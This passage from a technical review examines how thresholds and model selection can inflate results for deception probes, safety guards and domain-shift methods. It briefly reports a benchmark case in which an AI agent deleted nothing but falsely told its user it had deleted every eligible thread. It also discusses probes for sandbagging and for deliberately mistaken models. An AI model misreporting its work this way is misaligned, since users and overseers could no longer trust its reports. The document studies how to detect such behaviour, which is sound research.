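The effect of steering also shrank when the topic changed. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and tested them on politics, and vice versa. In the nine cases with a clear effect on the original topic, the median case kept 46.5% of that effect on the new topic. For this method, changing the topic reduced the effect by far more than tuning on the test questions could have increased it.

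### From a ranking to an alarm

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but an alarm needs a threshold. With a higher threshold, a detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more deception. Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different amounts of deception at the low false-alarm rates that a busy system needs.

Some detectors of false statements in answers about images use scores based on a model's uncertainty. *FaithSCAN* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that these scores need "carefully chosen thresholds" to produce decisions, and trains a classifier to give a verdict instead. A classifier still has a cut-off, often a probability of 0.5, and the best cut-off depends on how common false statements are.

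One way to summarise an alarm is F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of deceptive conversations that the alarm catches:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed).

Researchers who try every threshold on the test set and report the highest F1 use the test labels twice, once to choose the threshold and once to score it. The lowest F1 this method can produce is also misleadingly high. If half of the test conversations are deceptive, an alarm that goes off every time has an F1 of 0.67, so even a useless detector can get at least that score.

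A bigger problem is that the best threshold depends on the share of test conversations that are deceptive. Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for honest conversations and 2 for deceptive ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. The table compares two thresholds on a test set that is half deceptive and on 10,000 real conversations, of which 100 are deceptive.

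| Threshold | F1 on the test set | Deceptive conversations caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 honest conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best F1 on the test set | 0.84 | 87 | 1,957 |
| 1% false-alarm rate | 0.54 | 37 | 99 |

The threshold with the best F1 looks much better on the test set, but in use more than 95% of its alarms would be false and its F1 would drop to 0.08. The drop would come from the user's conversations containing far less deception than the test set, not from the threshold having scored best by chance.

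Fixing the false-alarm rate avoids this dependence on how common deception is. But researchers can still make an alarm look better than it is by using the test set's honest conversations to set its threshold. Suppose there are n of these conversations and the researchers put the threshold just above the highest score. The measured false-alarm rate is then zero. A new honest conversation is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1, so it has a 1/(n + 1) chance of ranking first and setting off the alarm. If the researchers instead choose the lowest threshold that flags k of the n, the expected false-alarm rate on new honest conversations is (k + 1)/(n + 1).

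| Honest test conversations | False alarms on the test set | Reported rate | Expected rate on new conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 2.0% |
| 200 | 2 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 1.1% |

These figures hold for any detector whose scores have no ties, as long as the new conversations come from the same source. They are also averages, so the true rate for a particular threshold can be higher. With 50 honest conversations and no false alarms, there is an 8% chance that the true rate is above 5%. Thresholds set on separate data have the same uncertainty, but the test set can then be used to estimate how many false alarms they cause.

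### An alarm for agents that misreport their work

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, under pressures such as a conflicting order or a broken tool. A judge model compared what each agent told the user with the record of its actions. One agent, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, ran out of searches while clearing an inbox and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. The benchmark classifies such explicit false claims as falsification.

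The researchers then replayed runs by Gemini agents through a smaller open model and trained probes on its activations. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. The table shows how many deceptive runs the probes caught at three thresholds. The false-alarm rate is counted over neutral turns, where a turn is one step of an agent's run. The last column covers falsification, concealment and evasive wording combined, with an AUROC of 0.943.

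| False alarms per neutral turn | Runs with falsification caught | Runs with any deception caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) | 7 of 39 (17.9%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) | 14 of 39 (35.9%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) | 29 of 39 (74.4%) |

Fourteen of the 37 runs with falsification scored between the 1% and 2% thresholds, so raising the permitted false alarm rate from 1% to 2% tripled the detection rate. The result is therefore sensitive to the threshold, but this is not evidence that Zhang and colleagues used test answers to choose one. They reported three settings, which lets readers see the sensitivity. Reporting only the AUROC, or only the last row, would have hidden it.

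The table also gives the detection rate per run but the false alarm rate per turn. Runs in the benchmark lasted 16 turns on average. If false alarms were independent across turns, a rate of 1% per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs.

The AUROC implies that the real share was much lower. At the 1% threshold, the probe missed 30 of the 37 runs with falsification, and all 30 rank below every honest run it flagged. An AUROC of 0.979 means only 2.1% of the pairs of one falsified and one honest run are in the wrong order, so the probe can have flagged at most about 2.6% of the 295 honest runs. Either the false alarms were concentrated in a few runs, or the neutral turns used to set the threshold were harder than those in the test runs. Either way, someone deploying the alarm would need the rate per run as well as the rate per turn.

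### A robot monitor with few harmless examples

A threshold can be noisy even when researchers set it without the test data. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, studied robot models that follow spoken-style instructions and can't refuse. They attached harmful reasons to ordinary kitchen tasks, such as turning on a stove so that a cat will burn its paws. They worded each harmful reason in three ways, with the harm implied, stated as a fact or announced bluntly, and paired it with a harmless reason for the same task.

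They trained a probe on the robot model's activations from four tasks and tested it on the fifth. They wanted a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the training tasks had only 40 to 47 harmless instructions. A single false alarm among these would exceed 2%, so the threshold was in effect just above the highest-scoring harmless instruction. By the formula above, the expected false-alarm rate is between 2.1% and 2.4%, and there is roughly a one in ten chance that the actual rate exceeds 5%.

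A single unusual instruction can also push such a threshold too high. For bluntly stated harm, the probe on the robot model π0.5 had an AUROC of about 0.97 but flagged only 16% of those instructions. For a probe on another model, the threshold was far too low in one of the five splits, and the probe flagged 6 of 10 harmless instructions. The small sample alone can't explain so large a failure, so the harmless instructions for the new task probably scored differently from those for the training tasks. Karne and Balaji call the thresholds noisy and the resulting rates indicative only.

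Karne and Balaji also tested guards, which are separate models that read the instruction before the robot acts. They first set each guard's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless chatbot prompts. With these thresholds, the guards flagged at most 6% of the instructions with implied harm. The sample of prompts was large but came from a different setting, so Karne and Balaji set the thresholds again on 71 harmless robot instructions from another benchmark.

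The table shows results for the strict version of the guard Qwen3Guard at progressively looser thresholds. A leak means the robot completed a harmful task and the guard raised no alarm.

| Harmless instructions flagged, other benchmark | Harmless instructions flagged, test set | Leaks, harm implied | Leaks, harm stated as a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 71 | 0 of 51 | 81% | 56% |
| 2 of 71 | 0 of 51 | 73% | 39% |
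| 4 of 71 | 0 of 51 | 50% | 17% |
| 7 of 71 | 0 of 51 | 36% | 3% |

Someone who set the threshold using the harmless instructions in the test set could choose the last row, or an even looser threshold, and report that the guard leaked 3% of the requests with stated harm and raised no false alarms. The same threshold raises false alarms on about 10% of the other benchmark's harmless instructions. Karne and Balaji instead report the first row, with a leak rate of 56%, as their main recalibrated result.

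That result is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 11% to 98%, because it depends on the one or two highest-scoring instructions out of 71. For the standard version of Qwen3Guard, allowing two false alarms among the 71 instead of one lowered the leak rate for stated harm from 85% to 19%.

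## Tuning on conditions a method is supposed never to have seen

A developer who knows that a guard will protect kitchen robots can reasonably tune it on instructions to kitchen robots. But if the developer claims that the guard also works in unseen settings, the tuning must not use labelled examples from those settings, because they would then no longer be unseen.

Researchers in three fields of machine learning measured the effect of this contradiction before safety researchers encountered it with language models. Most of the evidence concerns image classifiers that must handle a new style of picture or detect an unfamiliar object.

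### Three ways to choose a model for an unseen domain

In domain generalisation, researchers train a model on several kinds of data, called domains, and want it to work on another kind. With the PACS dataset, for instance, a model might learn from photos, paintings and cartoons and then have to classify sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a testbed that compares such methods under equal conditions. They set aside 20% of every domain for selection, tried 20 random configurations of each method, and picked one configuration by each of these rules:

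- Training-domain validation picks the configuration with the highest accuracy on the reserved photos, paintings and cartoons.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains each configuration without the photos, then without the paintings, then without the cartoons. It scores each version on the missing domain, picks the configuration with the best average, and retrains it on all three.
- Test-domain validation picks the configuration with the highest accuracy on the reserved sketches.

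Training-domain validation assumes that sketches resemble the training data. Leave-one-domain-out validation assumes that performance on a held-out training domain predicts performance on a new one. Test-domain validation needs neither assumption, because it selects models using labels for 20% of the sketches. The final score comes from the other 80%, so the winner's curse inflates it little, but a user without labelled sketches still can't use this oracle.

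Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask researchers to label oracle results as such and to limit access to the test domain. In their own tests, each method could query the test domain 20 times, once per configuration, and could not use it to decide when to stop training.

The table gives accuracy for four of the nine methods they compared. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all training data. IRM (invariant risk minimization) aims to learn features on which the same final classifier works best in every training domain. CORAL and MMD make the network's internal features statistically similar across domains.

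| Method and data | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, seven datasets | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM, seven datasets | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| CORAL, seven datasets | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD, seven datasets | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| Ordinary training, Colored MNIST only | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| IRM, Colored MNIST only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 70.2% |

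Across all nine methods, average accuracy was 2.3 points higher with test-domain validation than with training-domain validation. The order of the methods also changed, with five of the eight specialised methods beating ordinary training under test-domain validation, compared with two under training-domain validation. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the rules, so the main finding that the specialised methods added little doesn't depend on the choice of rule.

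### Colored MNIST

Most of IRM's improvement comes from a single artificial dataset, Colored MNIST, where the task is to separate handwritten digits below 5 from the rest. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that relies on the digit's shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Each digit has one of two colours, and the colour matches the label for 90% of the images in one training domain and 80% in the other, but for only 10% in the test domain.

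A model that uses only colour would therefore be right about 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test. Hemati and colleagues found that ordinary training gave 86.4% and 14.0% accuracy, respectively. The DomainBed figures are higher than 14% because they average over three versions of the test, each with a different domain held out.

Training-domain validation is bound to mislead here, because a model that uses colour beats one that uses shape by about ten points on held-out training images but loses to it by 65 points on test images. Leave-one-domain-out validation did even worse, perhaps because there are only two training domains. Each candidate trains on just one, so a method like IRM has no second domain to compare it with.

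IRM beat ordinary training on Colored MNIST by 11.7 points with test-domain validation but trailed it by 0.2 points with training-domain validation. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) cites this result as evidence that most of the gains on Colored MNIST vanish once researchers stop using the test environment for selection. Across the other six datasets, IRM trailed ordinary training under both rules, by 1.8 points with test-domain validation and 1.1 with training-domain validation.

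A paper can also reuse settings that were tuned in an earlier one. In Hemati and colleagues' experiment on Colored MNIST, the weight on each method's penalty jumps from 1 to 91,257.18 at training step 190, a schedule taken from an earlier grid search for IRM. With this schedule, IRM reached 65.6% on the test domain, and Hemati and colleagues' best method reached 74.0%, close to the ceiling of 75%. If the grid search used test accuracy, as Zhang and colleagues suggest was normal for this dataset, then every method trained with the schedule benefits from the test labels, even if the labels are never used for tuning again. Ordinary training has no such penalty, so it doesn't benefit. The ranking among the methods with penalties is less doubtful, because they all used a schedule tuned for IRM and IRM scored lowest of them.

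### Later measurements and current practice

The effect is smaller on larger and more natural datasets. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared configurations chosen on training domains with configurations chosen by test accuracy. Choosing by test accuracy gave an advantage of 0.07 to 1.26 points on groups of domains from two large image datasets. Some of that advantage is probably luck, since they used the same images to select and score the configuration. The advantage shrank by 35% to 79% when one configuration had to serve three test domains at once, so they recommend testing each model on several domains. They also describe a loophole in DomainBed that lets researchers use test results to narrow the range of configurations in advance and then follow the permitted rule within that range.

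Papers still differ in which data they use to select models. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) uses data from the test domain and openly compares this to consulting an oracle. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses training-domain validation. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising people's activities from sensor data, reports results under both methods but does not consider oracle selection valid for benchmarking.

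The difference can still be large. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared the checkpoint selected by validation on the training domains with the oracle checkpoint, the one from the same training run that was most accurate on the new domain. In one comparison, validation achieved about 53% of the oracle's gain in one test setting and 26% in another.

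Zhang and colleagues tried a compromise with hospital data, using a separate environment only to select models. In one artificial test, they added a feature made by flipping the correct answer some of the time. The flip rate was usually low in the training environments, 50% in the validation environment and 90% in the test environment. A model that relies on the feature will do badly in validation, so selecting on validation results favours models that ignore it. This approach needs no labels from the test environment, but researchers must guess which way conditions will change.

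### Domain adaptation

In unsupervised domain adaptation, the model gets labelled photos and unlabelled examples of the drawings it will have to classify. The labels for the drawings, called target labels, are supposed to be unavailable. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined 49 conference papers from 2015 to 2021, of which 35 came with official code. The code in 30 of the 35 repositories selected models using the full set of target labels, and the code in three more used some target labels or combined them with another criterion. None of the papers mentioned using the full set. Six papers named a selection method that needs no target labels (reverse validation, IWCV or DEV), but the code for five of them used an oracle.

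Musgrave and colleagues then reran methods from 20 papers. They tuned every method equally, still with target labels, and compared the best ones with DANN, an older method that trains a network to remove information about which domain an image came from. On the OfficeHome dataset, papers from 2021 reported an average lead of 20.3 points over DANN on the task where the gap was widest. In the rerun, giving old and new methods the same oracle reduced the widest gap to 7.9 points.

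They then replaced the target labels with validators, which are scores that estimate a model's accuracy without those labels. The table covers two validators, IM and DEV, and leaves out models that did badly on the labelled source data. The losses are measured against the best model the oracle found.

| Task | Lead of best method over DANN, with oracle | Accuracy lost with IM | Accuracy lost with DEV |
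|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNISTM (digits) | 2.1 points | 41.1 points | 28.3 points |
| Office31, Amazon to DSLR | 5.6 | 19.6 | 22.3 |
| Office31, DSLR to Webcam | 1.3 | 5.9 | 8.9 |
| OfficeHome, Art to Product | 5.1 | 5.6 | 12.6 |
| OfficeHome, Product to Art | 3.5 | 16.3 | 11.5 |
| Average over 11 tasks | 2.8 | 13.9 | 14.8 |

On all 11 tasks, using either validator instead of the oracle lost more accuracy than the gap between the best method and DANN. A third validator, SND, picked models that performed at chance level on every task. These losses are somewhat overestimated, because the oracle chose among a huge number of checkpoints and was scored on the same images it used to choose. Luck in that choice is unlikely to explain an average loss of 14 points.

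These losses come from choosing the method as well as its settings. A team that has already chosen a method usually loses less, but the amount differs between methods. On OfficeHome, GVB led DANN by 2.0 points with the oracle. When DEV chose the settings, GVB lost 16.0 points on average over the 11 tasks and DANN lost 5.5. If those averages held on OfficeHome, GVB would trail DANN by 8.5 points. This is only a rough estimate because the losses vary widely between tasks, but a two-point lead under an oracle is weak evidence about which method a user should pick.

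### Detectors tuned on the outliers they should catch

A classifier trained on ten kinds of object will often give a confident answer when shown an eleventh. An out-of-distribution detector is meant to flag such unfamiliar inputs, or outliers. Its developers can't know in advance what the outliers will be.

Yet researchers used to tune leading detectors on the outliers in the test, according to *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani, 2019). One detector, ODIN, alters each image slightly to raise the classifier's confidence, which tends to rise more for familiar images than for outliers. ODIN's developers chose the size of the alteration, and a second setting that softens the classifier's probabilities, on a sample of the outlier dataset used in the test. They chose both again for each new pair of familiar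 and outlier datasets. The developers of the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's activations lie from those typical of each known class, also suggested tuning on explicit outliers.

In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) proposed a test with three datasets. Researchers might take handwritten digits as the familiar data, tune the detector to tell digits from pictures of clothing, and then test whether it can tell digits from printed letters. They repeat this for every suitable combination of datasets and average the results.

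An ordinary classifier trained to separate familiar images from outliers was almost perfect when the test used the same two datasets, one familiar and one of outliers. When the test outliers came from a third dataset, its average accuracy over 308 combinations was 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Learning to tell digits from clothing, for example, is little help in recognizing letters as outliers. The two-dataset test most overrated the detectors with the most freedom to fit the tuning outliers. ODIN did best on realistic images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%.

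Techapanurak and colleagues found that tuning a detector on the test outliers can change which detector looks better. They compared the Mahalanobis detector with their own, which has no settings to tune on outliers. When they tuned the Mahalanobis detector on samples of the test outliers, it won 9 of 18 comparisons on one type of network. When they tuned it on other outliers, their own detector was consistently better, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC varied widely with the tuning data. The best tuning data were digits or letters for detecting pictures of clothing, and other photos or random noise for detecting a set of small everyday photos.

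Their own detector isn't entirely free of the problem, since a method can have no settings left to tune because its developers have already chosen them. They chose several parts of this detector's design by experiment, and one of these choices, a change to how the last layer trains, raised AUROC from 0.913 to 0.958 in a test on outliers.

Current benchmarks only partly avoid tuning on the test conditions. OpenOOD tunes detectors on a reserved part of one outlier dataset, then tests them on the rest of that dataset and on others. This is held-out selection for the first dataset and transferred selection for the others. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ranking of detectors on OpenOOD depends on which outliers researchers use for tuning.

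Mondal and colleagues tune the detector without outliers. They remove some of the known classes, retrain the classifier on the rest, and tune the detector to flag the missing classes. Compared with OpenOOD's own tuning, AUROC rose in 16 of 40 results and fell in 24, with an average loss of half a point. They call the two tuning methods generally comparable, which is fair for outliers similar to the known classes, where the average loss was 0.1 points. Missing classes imitate more distant outliers less well, and on the two ImageNet benchmarks all ten results for those outliers fell, by 1.7 points on average.

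Detectors with more settings again depended more on the tuning data. On outliers similar to the CIFAR-10 classes, PLF, which has seven settings, lost 3.0 points and fell from second place to fourth, while ReAct, which has one, gained 0.4 points and rose from fourth to second.

### Potential or completeness

The main argument for an oracle is that it measures a method's potential separately from the rule for tuning it. A method may be able to learn the right thing even though nobody yet knows how to choose its settings, and a bad rule would hide this. In domain adaptation, for example, a method called SymNets averaged 57.8 points lower accuracy with settings chosen by SND than with settings chosen by an oracle. In the smartphone study, one network scored 1.03 points below ordinary training with a checkpoint chosen by validation on the training domains, and 2.80 points above it with one chosen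 by the oracle. Training had therefore produced a good checkpoint, which a better rule might have selected. Musgrave and colleagues accept oracles in research as a way to find a method's highest possible accuracy.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz agree that methods without a selection rule can be useful "stepping-stones" and that an oracle is a reasonable way to evaluate them, but they call such methods incomplete. They argue that choosing settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model. Any rule for choosing them assumes something about how the new conditions relate to the old ones, and finding the right assumption is the main task of domain generalisation.

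Colored MNIST illustrates the problem. Suppose a program has a switch that makes it classify digits by either colour or shape. If a researcher sets the switch using labelled test images, the program scores 75%, the best possible result, even though it has no way of telling which cue will still work under new conditions. A limit of 20 queries would not prevent this, because the researcher needs only two, one for each setting.

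With the same access to the test domain, however, ordinary training reached only 58.5%, against 70.2% for IRM. The oracle comparison is therefore good evidence that IRM has settings that work and that ordinary training probably lacks them. A paper that claims success under unseen conditions also needs evidence that a user could find those settings without the test domain, which this comparison doesn't provide.

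*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) distinguishes choosing a configuration from designing the rule that chooses it. A rule that uses only training domains when applied can still depend on the test labels if its designers picked it because it did well on the benchmark's test domains. The study therefore fixed its own rule before training or testing anything on two further datasets.

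### New attacks and new kinds of deception

The same contradiction arises for a detector that is supposed to catch new attacks or new kinds of deception, and the three-dataset test applies there too. Researchers could take honest replies as the familiar data, choose the layer and threshold on one kind of deception, such as role-play, and test on another, such as sandbagging, repeating this for every pairing. The results from Natarajan and colleagues' best probe for each dataset instead show what a user might achieve if they already knew which kind of deception to expect.

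Safety research also has cases that resemble Colored MNIST. Natarajan and colleagues' default probe tended to score lies about known facts as less deceptive than honest statements, so a cue that indicated deception in the training data indicated honesty on these lies. More validation data similar to the training data would not have revealed this reversal.

Oracle selection added about two points in DomainBed and about 14 in domain adaptation, but neither figure can be used to predict how much it would add for a deception probe. Attackers can also adapt to a detector by trying different wordings until one gets past it, so even a test on a third, untouched dataset of existing attacks may be too optimistic.

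Mondal and colleagues' substitute for outliers would also be harder to use, because it depends on a clear list of known classes and on retraining the network many times. They say this retraining could take a lot of computation for large language models. Researchers could instead hold out known kinds of deception, but these may resemble one another more than they resemble kinds researchers have not yet thought of.

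It is also harder to say what a language model has never been trained on. Yu and colleagues found a version of this problem in image classifiers already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. On OfficeHome, retraining only the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy on new domains, and retraining the whole network gave 65.5%. They concluded that much of the accuracy came from ImageNet rather than the training domains. A language model's training data probably describes many scams, tricks and lies, so a probe may succeed on a "new" kind of deception partly because the model was trained on text about it. That would help users too, but only against kinds of deception that people have written about.

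Once a company has found a new attack and collected examples of it, tuning on them is legitimate, because the attack is no longer unseen. Musgrave and colleagues go further and argue that anyone with labelled examples from the target conditions should train on them, not just use them to choose among existing models.

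## Selection rules that need no test labels

A team with no labelled examples from its own setting can handle the choice of a layer, checkpoint or answer in four ways. It can use labels from another task, use a score that needs no labels, avoid choosing, or obtain a few labels where they help most.

### Labels borrowed from another task

Choosing a probe's layer by cross-validation on its training set needs no extra labels, but it assumes that the layer that best separates the training examples will also work well on real cases. Bajwa and Poesio chose their layers this way, but their deception data were so easy that all ten layers from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996, so the scores can't show which would work best elsewhere. At the chosen layer, 12, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.992 on a test set built like the training data, where only the instruction separates honest cases from deceptive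 ones. On role-play scenarios, where the replies themselves differ, the best score was 0.706.

Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained probes to tell a language model's correct answers from its wrong ones. They trained on the trivia question set TriviaQA, chose the layer with the highest validation score there, and kept that layer for two other question sets, HaluEval and PopQA. On all three language models, a small neural network had a higher validation score than three simpler probes, and it was also the best probe in five of the six tests on new data.

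The exception was the model Qwen2.5-3B on PopQA. The neural network's score fell from 0.792 in validation to 0.573, the lowest of the four, while the score of the simplest probe, a difference between two averages, rose from 0.541 to 0.672, the highest. One reason may be that PopQA's questions involve obscure and ambiguous names. Models often respond by asking for clarification, which the automatic labelling counts as wrong. Test labels also slightly influenced the choice of layer, because Bhandari and colleagues considered only layers that did significantly better than chance on the TriviaQA test set.

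Borrowed labels can favour a method that relies on quirks of the dataset they come from. A conventional probe reads the activations at the end of an answer and predicts whether the answer is correct, so it can exploit cues such as the answer's length. Bhandari and colleagues built a probe that can't succeed on such cues alone by adding "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether the added word was right. With the model Gemma 2 2B, the conventional probe scored slightly higher than theirs on the TriviaQA validation data (0.821 against 0.814), but 0.091 lower on HaluEval and 0.111 lower on PopQA.

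### The earliest informative layer

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, proposed a rule for choosing a layer that still works when the model's answers are false. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentions Bob. On addition problems, for example, the model learned to accept a sum for Bob only if its first digit was one too high. They trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's.

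Probes in the early layers detected little of any kind. In the middle layers, probes usually continued to track the correct answer when the prompt mentioned Bob, but in later layers they sometimes tracked the false answer that the model was about to give. Mallen and colleagues therefore choose the earliest layer that scores nearly as well as the best one on validation data similar to the training data. A layer l qualifies if

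AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (highest AUROC − 0.5).

If no layer qualifies, they use the middle one. This can happen only if every layer scores below 0.5, because otherwise the best layer would qualify.

The table gives invented scores for eight layers of a 32-layer model.

| Layer | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation AUROC | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

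The best layer has a validation AUROC of 0.96, which is 0.46 above chance. To qualify, a layer must reach at least 95% of that margin, or an AUROC of at least 0.937. The rule picks layer 16, whereas taking the highest score would pick layer 28. Layer 16's validation AUROC is 0.02 lower, but it is less likely to follow the model's output.

In the hardest test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The best kind of probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 at the layer chosen by the rule. That recovered 75% of the gap between a probe that follows Bob's mistakes and a probe trained and tested on Alice's correct answers. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's own prompts recovered 98%, so the activations contained nearly all the information. The choice of layer accounts for only part of this difference, which reflects everything that borrowed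 labels miss.

The earliest-informative-layer rule depends on validation scores that rise gradually through the network. If the training data are so easy that an early layer is almost perfect, the rule picks that layer. Von Klinski and colleagues chose layer 4 because it was the earliest of several layers tied for the best score. On the same scores, the earliest-informative-layer rule would have picked layer 4 or an earlier one, because it also accepts layers that score slightly below the best.

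How far a team can rely on labels borrowed from other questions also depends on the kind of probe. The score on Alice's easy questions predicted the score on Bob's hard ones well for contrast-consistent search (CCS), which learns from statements and their negations, but much less well for probes trained with labels. However, CCS recovered only 54% of the gap.

### Majority vote and confidence

The usual way to choose among a model's answers without labels is majority voting, which takes the most common answer. It relies on the model giving the correct answer more often than any single wrong one. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives no wrong answer more than 30% of the time, the vote will almost certainly be right with enough samples. But if the correct answer comes up 30% of the time and one wrong answer 40%, more samples make the vote almost certainly wrong.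 With 16 samples, an oracle that picks a correct answer whenever one appears would succeed in this second case more than 99% of the time.

On the 128 mathematics problems that Iyengar analysed, voting recovered a little under a quarter of the oracle's gain over a single answer.

Choosing by confidence assumes that a model is more certain when it is right. In Sukumar and Thayasiyam's test with cropped images, this rule recovered only 3 of the 67 points between a random choice and the oracle, although the test was unusually hard because it included only images that the classifier had already got wrong. Voting and confidence can both fail when a model makes the same mistake consistently, because the wrong answer then gets many votes and high confidence. Selectors that use evidence from outside the model, such as the public tests on LiveCodeBench, can do much better.

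### Scores from unlabelled target data

Validators for unsupervised domain adaptation estimate a model's accuracy on the target data without the target labels, and each rests on its own assumption.

| Validator | What it measures | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | Accuracy on the labelled source data | The two domains are alike | It can prefer a model that hasn't adapted at all |
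| Entropy | Certainty of the predictions on the target data | Certain models are accurate | A model that confidently puts every image in one class gets the best possible score |
| DEV | Errors on source data, with more weight on examples that resemble the target data | Errors on similar examples carry over | The score can become extremely large for technical reasons |
| SND | How closely each target example resembles many others | Good models form tight groups | A model that puts everything in one group scores well |
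| ClassAMI | Agreement between the predicted classes and groups found by a clustering program | The true classes form separate groups | The groups may reflect something else, such as drawing style |

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tested eight validators, including these five, on a million checkpoints. The checkpoints came from ten training methods with 100 settings each, on 31 tasks. For each task, they measured how closely each validator's ranking of the checkpoints correlated with the ranking by true accuracy.

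An ordinary rank correlation can make a validator look much more useful than it is. A user keeps only the checkpoint with the highest score, so a validator that puts a terrible checkpoint first is useless, even if it ranks almost all the others correctly. Musgrave and colleagues therefore used a rank correlation that gives more weight to the checkpoints with the highest scores or accuracies. On one task with household objects, entropy had an ordinary correlation of 84.5, where 100 is perfect, but a weighted correlation of 24.7. Checkpoints with accuracies from 40% to 70% all had nearly the same entropy. SND did worst overall, and for one training method its weighted correlation was −81.9, so it mostly preferred the less accurate checkpoints.

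With the best validator for each training method, accuracy was 1.7 to 6.3 points lower than with the oracle. The same team's earlier study found a loss of 14 points. The losses are smaller here partly because the user has already picked a training method and only needs to pick its settings and checkpoint.

Two validators can behave more differently than their averages suggest. On DomainNet126, a large set of photos, paintings and drawings, a model without adaptation averages 50.3%. A training method called MCC reaches 61.6% with the oracle and 60.9% with ClassAMI, which recovers 93% of the oracle's gain. The older method DANN reaches 57.2% with the oracle, but source accuracy recovers none of that gain, and its result on each of the 12 tasks was within 0.1 points of the unadapted model's. Source accuracy ranked most checkpoints sensibly but put the unadapted model first, probably because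 adaptation slightly lowers accuracy on the source data.

### Treating every unlabelled case as abnormal

A hospital may have many brain scans from healthy people and many unlabelled scans, some of which show disease. *AUCp* (Siddiquee, Rafsani and colleagues, 2026) chooses a checkpoint for a disease detector by treating every unlabelled scan as diseased. It computes each checkpoint's AUROC between these scans and the known healthy ones, called the pseudo-AUC, and keeps the checkpoint with the highest value.

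The labels behind this score are often wrong, but the score can still rank detectors correctly. Suppose a share π of the unlabelled scans show disease, and the detector treats new healthy scans just like the known ones. A random unlabelled scan then outranks a random healthy one with a probability equal to the true AUC if it shows disease, and one half if it doesn't. On average,

pseudo-AUC = π × AUC + (1 − π) × 0.5.

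A detector with a higher true AUC therefore has a higher pseudo-AUC. In the Alzheimer's data, 268 of the 653 unlabelled scans came from patients, so π is 0.41 and a true AUC of 0.65 corresponds to a pseudo-AUC of about 0.56.

Siddiquee and colleagues justify the method differently, by showing that the assumed labels match the true ones with an AUC of 1 − k/n, where n is the number of healthy scans and k the number of those that are unlabelled. This AUC approaches 1 when the known healthy scans greatly outnumber the unlabelled ones. In the Alzheimer's data, k is 385 and n is 886, so it is only 0.57. Yet across checkpoints of the Brainomaly detector, the pseudo-AUC correlated at about 0.96 with the true AUC. The formula with π explains why, because ranking checkpoints requires a consistent relationship between the two AUCs rather than nearly correct labels.

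The detector's developers had previously chosen checkpoints by how realistic the images of healthy brains each one generated looked. That measure's correlation with the true AUC was 0.57 on one half of the Alzheimer's data and 0.48 on the other. Switching to the pseudo-AUC improved Brainomaly's detection in seven of eight comparisons. In the eighth, on headache patients, the AUC fell from 0.912 to 0.863, although Siddiquee and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent.

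The method fails if the detector scores the known healthy scans differently from new healthy ones. A detector that has memorised its training scans could give them all low scores and every new scan a high score. Its pseudo-AUC would then be 1 even if it couldn't recognise disease. Siddiquee and colleagues argue that this can't happen when the training scans represent all healthy anatomy, but a detector can memorise even a varied collection. Computing the pseudo-AUC on healthy scans kept out of training would reduce the risk.

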